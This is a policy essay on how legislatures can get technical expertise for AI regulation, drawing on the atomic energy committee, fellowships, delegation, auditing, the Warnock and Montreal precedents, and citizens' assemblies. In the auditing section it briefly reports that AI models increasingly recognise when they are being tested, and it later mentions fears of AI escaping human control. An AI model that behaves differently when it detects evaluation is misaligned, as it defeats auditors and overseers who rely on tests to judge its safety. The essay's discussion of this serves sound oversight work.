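More expertise isn't always better. In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and gave it control of every bill on atomic energy. The committee had nine members from each chamber, at most five of them from the same party. Unlike most joint committees, it could write legislation, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear programme, had to keep it fully informed. Some members served for decades and learned a great deal. They also saw secrets that their colleagues didn't, which left the rest of Congress almost unable to check them.

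The committee became an advocate for the industry. In the 1950s its leading Democrats pushed the Commission to build power reactors faster. In 1957 the committee steered a law through Congress that capped total compensation for a reactor accident at $560 million, most of it public money. A study for the Commission that year had estimated the damage from the worst accident it considered at up to $7 billion, so the cap would have covered about 8% of that. Private companies wouldn't build reactors without some such limit, so a member who wanted nuclear power had a decent reason to vote for it. But Congress had left the whole decision to a committee whose members wanted nuclear power.

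This is capture, in which a body meant to regulate or advise serves the industry it deals with, though here it required no bribery. The committee attracted members who found the subject exciting, and their influence depended on the field's growth. This fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, in which a chamber gains little from protecting a strongly biased committee. The committee also held long public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 and 1959, so it was never simply a mouthpiece. By the 1970s, doubts about reactor safety had spread well beyond it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had been both promoting and regulating reactors, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

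Ted Lieu's private proposal for a select committee on AI raises the same risk. A single committee would have more reason to master the subject than the several that now share it. It should probably have power to investigate but not to write the law alone, and its members should rotate. A general technology office faces less of this risk because it also covers medicine, energy and weapons, so its staff don't depend on the growth of one industry.

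### Do staff change anything?

Staff want more help. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional aides that the Brennan Center cites, 81% called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The difference between these figures overstates the unmet need, because the 24% leaves out aides who were fairly satisfied.

Congressional committees have a third fewer staff than in 1994, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*. Between 1994 and 2015, the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27% of its employees and the Government Accountability Office lost nearly 35%. Congress also became more partisan over the same years, and leaders took over more of the drafting, so it is hard to tell how much the staff cuts contributed to worse laws.

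Advocates of more staff often point to studies of how bills are worded. In one, bills that used the language of research were 82% more likely than others to become law. But a sponsor who is determined to pass a bill will both do more research and work harder for votes, so the research may not be why the bill passed. These studies also don't show that the laws were good.

Comparisons between states bear more directly on the worry about lobbyists. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that legislatures with fewer resources were more likely to pass model bills written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of companies and conservative legislators. Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the text of state laws in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019) and found that legislatures with less staff, pay and session time copied more from other states. Better-resourced and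 worse-resourced legislatures differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the theory of information subsidies. It is also the best reason to think that a few more staff would affect AI bills, which states have been copying from one another since 2023.

Staff can also misinform legislators about what voters want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about a hundred senior aides how many of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Most aides were badly wrong. Over 90% underestimated support for background checks, and aides who had more contact with business groups made larger errors. Few aides answered the survey, so the exact figures may not hold for all aides. An office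 that hires an AI specialist still has to find out what its voters want, and a specialist who spends every week with AI companies may be an especially poor judge of that.

The randomised evidence is thinner and concerns single briefings. In Zelizer's experiment, briefings from a caucus staffer raised cosponsorship by about 4.5 percentage points. Nobody has randomly assigned permanent technical aides to legislators. A legislature with money for ten new posts and thirty offices asking for them could test the effect by allocating the posts by lottery.

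### Fellowships

Fellowships bring technical people into a legislature quickly, at little or no cost to it. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices and on committees. The Horizon Fellowship sends people who know about emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains people already working in government, through a fellowship for mid-career conservatives. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior officials, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

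Critics question the motives of the outside groups that pay for technical staff. TechCongress has relied mostly on charitable foundations. In October 2023 Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows whom a scientific society had placed in Senate offices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is funded by donations, so a member whose aide goes on one of its trips should ask who paid for the trip.

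Funders of fellowships can influence a member's office without giving orders, because they choose which subjects to pay for and which applicants to accept. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship, for example, already tend to worry about AI safety. Defenders of fellows argue that they take orders from the member, who can ignore them, but as with lobbyists' free research, the main effect is on what an office spends its time on. If foundations worried about catastrophe pay for most of the free experts, offices will hear more about biological weapons than about hiring software. If companies pay, offices will hear more about the cost of regulation.

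Fellows are still useful. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that he broadly approves of them, especially when technical people stay in government as a result, but asked why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself. Blair, who watched many scientists try the work, says moving from a laboratory to advising politicians is hard but sometimes succeeds. A fellow on a one-year placement may spend much of it learning how Congress works and leave soon after becoming useful.

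A legislator who takes a fellow can limit the risks at little expense by publishing the funder's name, keeping the fellow away from bills that would directly affect the funder, and budgeting for a permanent job at the end of the fellowship. She should also have someone else on the staff read the fellow's memos. An office takes on a fellow because it can't tell good technical advice from bad, and without another technical person it can't judge the fellow's advice either.

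### Rebuilding the office in 2026

On 29 October 2026, five members introduced a bill to revive the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads the bill, and Jay Obernolte is its only Republican sponsor so far. The office would answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO and the research service, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Sean Casten, another sponsor, says he wants the office because he trusts his own judgment on energy but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity (Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

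Answering questions within two weeks would address the old complaint that the office's work came too late. If ordinary members can ask the questions, it would also give the office the wide support it lacked in 1995. Two weeks would still have been too slow for the moratorium, because the House voted less than two weeks after its committee published the text. The office would probably draw some of its staff from universities, industry and research groups for up to a year at a time, which would bring back the problems of fellowships. Someone on leave from an AI company shouldn't advise Congress on that company's duties.

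Earlier versions did not pass. Takano's 2019 bill had 51 cosponsors, only one of them a Republican, and the next two had 31 and 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis was the one Republican who kept pressing the idea in the Senate. In 2025, two days after announcing that he would not seek re-election, he cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. He and Obernolte both favour limiting what states can do about AI, so a legislator can want Congress to have its own experts without supporting strict regulation.

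Graves and Schuman wanted both a larger GAO team and a small new office to look ahead at emerging technologies. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress asked to study the matter, recommended in 2019 that Congress strengthen the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and add an adviser to help committees hire technical staff. It didn't assess reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had declined to do that for over two decades. The academy was right to emphasize committee staff, because committees need people with time to read the reports they receive.

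Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it doesn't need to pass Takano's bill. A new majority could put money in the budget instead, as Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* points out. The Democratic House tried this in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The Senate would have to agree this time as well.

Takano's new bill doesn't specify any funding. Supporters' latest request was again $6 million, less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying between July and September. That would pay for about 26 people at the research service's 2019 spending per employee. Graves now thinks a proper replacement would cost closer to $100 million a year, according to Transformer. Twenty-six people could answer many questions from members in two weeks each, but they couldn't also run the long studies that made the old staff worth consulting.

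## Expert bodies outside the legislature

An office of 26 people could answer members' questions, but it couldn't test a frontier model or inspect the company that built it. Legislatures leave such work to outside bodies, and usually have to give those bodies some of their own power. In this arrangement, called delegation, a law assigns technical decisions to an agency, panel or auditor.

### What a legislature gives up

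If Congress wants AI companies to protect their models from theft, it can write the security rules into a statute or have an agency write them. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare this to a firm's choice between making a part itself and buying it from a supplier. Members lack the time and knowledge to write the rules well in committee, and they are tempted to add favours for their districts. When they delegate, they lose some control, because an agency also responds to the president, to lobbyists and to its own staff. Members delegate until delegating more would hurt them more than it helps.

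Airline safety and tax are their two main examples. Legislators win no votes for safe flights but face intense scrutiny after a crash. Congress and the president also both want fewer crashes, so Congress willingly leaves the rules to an agency. Tax law is just as complicated, but members can take credit for giving a particular industry a tax break, so they write it themselves in great detail.

An agency also has more reason than a committee to learn its subject, because an agency's rules take effect without a vote, while the full chamber can amend whatever a committee proposes.

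To test the theory, Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 major federal laws from 1947 to 1992. They scored each law by taking the share of its main provisions that left a decision to the executive, then reducing that share according to how many of 14 kinds of restriction the law imposed, such as expiry dates, spending caps and public hearings. A law with 40 provisions, 20 of them delegating, and 7 of the 14 restrictions would score 50% × ½ = 25%. The average was 18%. Scores were about 4 points lower when the president's party didn't control both chambers. They were higher on complex subjects and when the committee in charge had unusual views for its party. The committee result fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument that a chamber learns less from a biased committee.

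The scores are crude because a provision on who signs a form counts as much as one on who sets a safety limit. Epstein and O'Halloran also judge a subject's complexity partly by how many hearings its committee held, though controversial subjects attract hearings too.

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, examine the same distrust through the wording of statutes. The further apart legislators and officials are on policy, the more reason legislators have to spell out what officials must do. But detailed laws take staff and time to write. When they compared American states' laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, distrust produced longer laws mainly where legislatures had the resources to write them.

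A legislature that knows little about a subject and distrusts the agency can't write the details of a law itself and doesn't want anyone else to. Congress has been roughly in that position on frontier AI. From January a Democratic House will face a Republican president, so on Epstein and O'Halloran's evidence any law that passes will probably give officials less freedom than it would under unified government.

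State legislators have also left technical decisions to the regulated companies, an option the theory mostly ignores. California, for example, lets each developer set its own danger thresholds. Industry can supply the numbers even when legislators write them into law. Congress fixed import taxes product by product in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, and it got most of the figures from the industries that the taxes protected.

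### Delegating after Loper Bright

Until 2024, Congress could delegate decisions to agencies by writing vague statutes. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case, federal courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

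Congress can still delegate if it does so openly. The majority opinion cites a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues. A frontier AI law could use the same wording for "dangerous capability", and a court would mostly check that the agency had stayed within its authority and given reasons. Words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" also leave an agency some room. Courts still have to defer to agencies on findings of fact.

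In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters that judges would now control. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, thinks such fears are exaggerated and sees the ruling mostly as the Court's statement of its independence from the president.

For AI, the ruling matters most when Congress fails to foresee a question, since members can't name who should answer a question they haven't thought of. For example, a federal law might set a compute threshold for "training" a model, but developers now also get large improvements after training by letting a model use more computing power on each answer. A judge would decide whether the law's wording covered that, although an agency might have decided it before the ruling. Legislators who can't predict such questions should ask for a sentence giving the agency power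 to define the key terms. The ruling applies only to federal agencies, so state courts will treat California's or New York's regulators according to their own states' rules.

### Four jobs for outside experts

Expert bodies on AI do four different jobs, and few of them can make a company do anything.

| Job | Current example | What it can require of a company | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
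| Report what is known | International AI Safety Report | Nothing | Goes out of date quickly |
| Test models | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing, since companies cooperate voluntarily | Depends on the companies and the government of the day |
| Write and enforce rules | EU AI Office, with a scientific panel | Documents, access to models and, through the Commission, fines | Needs staff as skilled as the companies' own |
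| Audit companies | Auditors under the Illinois law, from 2028 | Evidence that it follows its own framework | The company chooses and pays the auditor |

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is part of a series that governments launched after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China nominated an expert, but the United States, home to most frontier AI companies, isn't on the list. The writers had full control of the content. They made no policy recommendations, for much the same reason that the former Office of Technology Assessment stopped making them.

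The report is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Those that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. But a yearly report is slow for this subject. The February edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, the estimate was out of date within months.

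The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025 with 40 members, who serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. It covers AI's effects more broadly than Bengio's team, who limited their report to frontier risks partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. Neither body can obtain internal information that a company refuses to share.

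Testing bodies can see more, but only if companies agree. No British law requires a company to give the AI Security Institute a model before release. The institute is also part of the department that promotes Britain's AI industry, so a minister who dislikes a result could put pressure on the institute.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives members of Congress who want to rely on the government's experts very little to read. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. It has still done some work, including a test of chemistry risks made with the company Scale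 AI, which released it in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The EU has gone furthest in giving experts legal powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the office. In a form of fire-alarm oversight, the panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. An alert allows the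 Commission to investigate but doesn't oblige it to.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor checks whether a company does what it promised. In the accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026, six American companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

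According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), the companies later set deadlines of 31 December for each to hire an auditor and 31 January for each to have minimum internal standards in place. The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards, which the company itself writes. Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but who sits on it will matter more than its size.

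Illinois has stricter terms, including a ban on payment that depends on the findings, but the developer still picks its auditor and can pick a more lenient one the next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund the assessors.

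An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For two years, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund, and had a sample of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

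The lesson applies only partly to AI. An inspector who measures a chimney's smoke twice can expect similar readings. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so even an honest auditor may get a misleading result. Changing who pays auditors would remove their reason to overlook problems, but they also need reliable tests.

### What California's experts changed

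When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and open their models to outside assessment. It also warned against relying on compute alone to decide which companies a law covers.

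SB 53 had started that January as a much smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing centre. After the report, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, added the duties to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The final law kept the compute threshold but added the revenue test and a yearly review of the definitions. An amended version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote.

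SB 1047 had already contained whistleblower protections, incident reports and audits, so the expert group did not originate these ideas. It gave the governor, who had vetoed them, a respectable reason to sign some of them a year later. That was still useful, because a bill needs a signature as well as good drafting. But the experts' support for outside assessment did not save the audits, which companies would have found the most burdensome part.

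### Fourteen days

AI policy raises both technical and moral questions, as fertility treatment did in Britain. The first baby conceived in a laboratory was born in 1978, and scientists could then keep human embryos alive outside the body and experiment on them. In 1982 the government asked a committee of 16 people to advise on what the law should allow. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its members included doctors, social workers, a theologian and one embryo specialist, Anne McLaren.

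McLaren explained that a faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo at about 15 days. Around then an embryo loses the ability to split into twins, so one can argue that an individual begins to exist. But development is gradual, and no experiment could show that an embryo on day 16 deserves protection it didn't deserve on day 13. In 1984 the committee proposed a 14-day limit and said openly that it wanted a precise rule to calm public anxiety. It also proposed a regulator to license every clinic and research project.

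Three members of the Warnock Committee opposed all research on embryos, and many MPs agreed with them. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to ban it, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. Scientists and patients had campaigned hard in between, so the 14-day limit doesn't fully explain the change. But MPs could understand the limit without studying embryology and defend it to a worried constituent, and an inspector needs only a dated record to check it. The chair of the resulting regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, cannot be a doctor or embryo researcher, and such people must make up less than half of the other members.

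The 14-day rule also stopped almost no embryo research for a quarter of a century, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for anywhere near that long until 2016, when two teams got close. Now that the rule does restrict research, the regulator has proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

Neither compute thresholds nor capability thresholds in AI law have both of the 14-day rule's advantages. Anyone with the records can check whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, but that number doesn't correspond to anything people fear. A rule against models that could help a novice make a nerve agent addresses a real fear, but very few people can tell whether a model is that capable. A rule such as "no release until outside testers have had the model for 30 days" would be closer to the 14-day rule, because a legislator could explain it in a sentence and a clerk could check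 it. It wouldn't ensure that the testers did a good job, and Warnock's committee wanted a regulator as well as a limit for the same kind of reason.

### Rules that tighten as evidence comes in

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They agreed to halve their use of the main group, CFCs, by the end of the century. At the time, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. About two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced strong evidence that CFCs had caused it.

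The signatories had prepared for this. The treaty requires them to review its limits at least every four years, on the advice of expert panels that report beforehand. It works like this:

1. Panels report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and which uses of the chemicals now have substitutes.
2. Governments meet and decide whether to tighten the limits.
3. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty.
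4. The tighter limits bind every member, with no new treaty for national legislatures to ratify. Adding a new chemical does need ratification.

The first expert reports under the Montreal Protocol showed that halving CFC use wouldn't be enough to protect the ozone layer. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

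A national legislator could vote for the Montreal Protocol once, without becoming an expert in atmospheric chemistry. Governments, not the protocol's expert panels, made the final decision on limits. It helped that some panel members came from companies that used CFCs, because they knew which products could do without them.

A frontier AI law could handle the evidence dilemma well by imposing modest duties now, requiring an expert panel to report on a fixed date, and letting a named agency change the duties within limits set by the legislature. The European Commission can already revise its compute threshold in this way. The panel should also be able to recommend looser rules when a threshold starts to catch ordinary models.

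The ozone panels had a large advantage in being able to measure the atmosphere from aircraft, satellites and the ground without a chemical company's permission. An AI panel with no legal right to AI companies' evidence could review only what the companies choose to publish. Damage to the ozone layer was also gradual enough for a review every four years, but AI would probably need one at least once a year.

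### How a non-expert can judge experts

All these arrangements assume that legislators can pick good experts, which seems hard for people who can't judge the science themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes evidence that a novice can use when two apparent experts disagree, without following the technical argument. This evidence includes the experts' track records, their interests, how they behave in debate and how many other experts agree with them. Credentials also help, since they show what other experts thought of someone.

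Goldman thought track records were the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. AI experts often make claims that can be checked this way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and forecasters with excellent general records for the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts' average estimate was 8.6%, and the forecasters' was 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The AI experts did better, though both estimates were far too low. A good record of predicting what AI will be able to do is weaker evidence that someone can predict whether it will cause a disaster, because no one has a record of predicting that.

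An expert's interests can make a claim more or less credible. A company scientist who says the company's model is safe is saying what the employer wants to hear. The AI company employees who warned in September 2026 that their own products could threaten human existence had less to gain, though such warnings could also advertise how powerful the products are. Fei-Fei Li is a clearer case because she had founded an AI start-up and publicly opposed SB 1047. Her support for disclosure rules a year later was therefore stronger evidence for legislators than the same advice from one of the bill's sponsors.

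Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached it independently. Suppose a legislator thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each expert is right 70% of the time. If one expert endorses the claim, it becomes 70% likely. If a second expert agrees after separate work, the probability rises to 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, and a third raises it to about 93%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, it stays at 70%. A letter with a thousand signatures may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of the person who drafted it.

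Bengio's report is more useful here because its advisers are known to disagree. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that it will spread slowly like earlier technologies. The report includes a disclaimer that they haven't endorsed every sentence. But a legislator can reasonably rely on its agreed findings, such as that testing models before release has become harder, and treat the matters it leaves open as unsettled.

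How experts argue is the weakest of Goldman's tests, because a speaker's fluency does not show whether they are right. A legislator learns more from whether an expert answers the other side's best objection than from how smoothly the expert talks. At a hearing, members could ask two opposed experts each to write down a prediction for the next year that the other disputes. A year later, the committee would have a track record for each expert.

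With AI there is a further problem, because experts who disagree may simply have seen different evidence. Anyone presenting a finding about a frontier model should therefore be able to answer these questions:

- Did you test the model yourself, or read the company's account?
- Was it the version that the public now uses?
- Who chose the tests, and how long did you have?
- Could the company have stopped you from publishing?
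- Who paid you?

None of them needs technical knowledge to ask, and most of the answers are one sentence long.

### Who elected the experts?

Delegation gives decisions to people whom voters can't remove. The law professor David Schoenbrod argued that it also lets legislators avoid responsibility, a case that Epstein and O'Halloran set out in order to dispute. Legislators can vote for safe AI, leave the agency to decide who bears the cost, and then join the complaints about the agency. Experts also have their own views on how much risk is tolerable, a question their science can't settle.

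Epstein and O'Halloran reply that Congress keeps more control than critics suppose, as the average score of 18% suggests. If members delegated mainly to avoid hard choices, they would be unlikely to write tax law and set the minimum wage themselves. But Epstein and O'Halloran's account partly supports Schoenbrod. They say that Congress delegates most freely where failure would be drastic and success earns no credit. A legislator trying to avoid blame would delegate in the same areas, and frontier AI safety fits the description well.

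The better reply is that without delegation, well-informed elected members seldom make the decision. Huber and Shipan note that few citizens have ever read any part of a law, and that they care about the result. When Congress did not act on frontier AI safety, the president and six companies set the terms in an accord that no legislator voted on. An agency acting under a statute would be more accountable than the parties to that accord, since Congress could call its head to testify, amend its powers or cut its budget.

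In both precedents, politicians also kept the moral decision. MPs decided whether to allow research on embryos and for how long, and the regulator applies the limit. Governments decide how fast to phase out a chemical after the panels report what would happen at each speed. An AI law can divide the work the same way. Legislators, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly, decide how much risk or delay is acceptable and write that into the statute, and the experts decide whether a given model meets that standard.

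Some of the 14 restrictions that Epstein and O'Halloran counted would suit such a law, including an expiry date, public hearings and regular reports. A requirement that somebody outside the agency, such as Congress's own auditors, check its work may be the most useful to members who can't judge that work for themselves. It was also the rarest restriction, found in only 7% of the laws.

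## Citizens' assemblies

Legislators who leave the testing of AI models to experts still have to decide how much risk or delay the country should accept. Polls are a poor guide to public opinion on this because people answer in seconds and a change of wording can move the result by 30 points or more. A citizens' assembly gives people more time to consider the question. Residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

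*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll, commissioned by Alex Bores's new organisation, in which voters of both parties said the American public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. They want a say, but few of them would spend many evenings preparing for it. An assembly avoids this problem by asking a hundred or so people to study the issue for everyone else.

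### Why members have a reason to learn

Suppose an assembly has 101 members and votes by simple majority. If 100 of them voted by coin toss, they would tie 8% of the time, and the last member would decide. Most assemblies only advise, so suppose also that the government follows their advice one time in ten. A member's vote then has about a 1 in 125 chance of changing policy, compared with 1 in 60 million for the average voter in a presidential election.

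Those odds are more than enough to make studying worthwhile for a member who cares about other people. For a purely selfish member, ten hours of study are worth 80 cents, compared with a six-thousandth of a cent for a voter, but that is still far less than the $300 the time costs. This is one reason organisers pay people to come. Belgium's panel on AI gave each member €320 for three weekends, or about €53 a day, along with meals, childcare and hotel rooms for those who lived far away. The pay is low, but it removes some of the reasons for saying no.

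Members are paid the same whether or not they listen, so pay can't motivate them to learn. But listening takes little extra effort once they have given up the weekend and the organisers have provided the evidence. Each member's vote also counts, and members have to explain their views to one another. Somin and Friedman disagreed about which of these two incentives makes jurors inform themselves, but an assembly provides both, so it should work whichever of them is right. It also reduces inadvertent ignorance, because members hear about things they would never have thought to look up.

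Everybody outside the room learns nothing directly. They benefit only if legislators act on the result, or if they treat it as a cue.

### The steps, and the choice at each

1. Mandate. The body that convenes the assembly writes the question and says what it will do with the answer. British Columbia asked a narrow question in 2004: should the province change how it elects its legislature, and if so, to what? Belgium asked its panel for a view on the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe. A narrow question produces an answer legislators can use, but it lets the organisers rule out options in advance.
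2. Selection. Organisers write to random addresses, then draw from the people who say yes so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. The main choice is size. A random sample of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points and a sample of 400 about 5, but 60 people can write a report together and 400 can't.
3. Briefing. Members need the main facts and the best case for and against each option. Organisers can write this themselves or have people on both sides approve it.
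4. Questioning experts. Members agree on questions in small groups and put them to a panel. Organisers usually pick the experts, but they can also let members ask for others.
5. Deliberation. Members talk in small groups with a facilitator, who keeps anyone from dominating. Organisers have to choose how many days to pay for.
6. Voting. Members can vote on a text they wrote together, or fill in a private questionnaire on proposals that somebody else wrote. A private vote puts less pressure on people to agree.
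7. Official reply. The government can promise a written answer by a fixed date, a debate in parliament or a referendum, or it can promise nothing.

Assemblies vary widely in cost. British Columbia's had 160 members plus a chair, met on about a dozen weekends, held 50 public hearings and cost C$5.5 million, or about C$34,000 a member. Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends in 2020, had 108 members and cost about £520,000, or under £5,000 a member. Each cost less than the $7.5 million that three AI companies spent on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026.

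### Belgium's panel on AI

Belgium held a national panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency's official account, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), reports that organisers wrote to 16,200 people, 1,170 volunteered, and 60 took part over three weekends. Half of the letters went to less well-off people, who volunteer less often. Only three members dropped out.

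On the first day, members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI. They then chose their own themes, questioned experts and wrote nine key messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them, that people should keep final responsibility in medicine and defence, and that governments should tell the public much more about AI. Members approved every message almost unanimously.

On a five-point scale, their average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. There was no control group, so other events that spring may explain part of these changes.

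The organisers reported no test of the panel's knowledge, and they deliberately left out any account of how AI works because, they said, the panel's expertise was "social and human, not technological". One member abstained on the message about human control because he felt he couldn't contribute much to the debate, and others thought the panel had too little information to say much about economics.

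The panel came too late to affect the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had settled in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. A press release from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, admitted that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the Act. An official promised to pass the panel's messages on to politicians. Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers had never designed it to serve a concrete policy aim. The panel's mandate supports this conclusion, since it asked for a vision rather than recommendations.

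### Deliberative polls with Meta and other companies

James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. His Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI with Meta. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run the 2023 poll, says Meta sponsored it.

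*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes that forum, which had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, participants attended two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give advice and one on how chatbots should interact with people. They considered 38 proposals, including whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with one.

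The organisers also tested participants' knowledge. The table shows the percentage of Americans who answered correctly before and after, and the percentage-point gain elsewhere.

| Question | US before | US after | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A way of using chatbots | 69.1 | 76.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +5.4 |
| Challenges of using them | 51.2 | 63.4 | +12.6 | +13.2 | +3.2 |
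| How chatbots work | 29.5 | 37.3 | +5.5 | +6.3 | −1.7 |
| What "hallucination" means | 34.0 | 49.6 | +20.5 | +16.4 | +7.4 |
| What data the models train on | 19.5 | 24.4 | +13.6 | +8.3 | +4.4 |

The average gain ranged from about 4 points in Brazil to 11 in Germany. That is decent for a weekend's discussion, but most American participants still couldn't say how a chatbot works. On questions with a single right answer, scores rose most where "don't know" answers fell, so participants seem to have learned things they didn't know more than they corrected mistaken beliefs.

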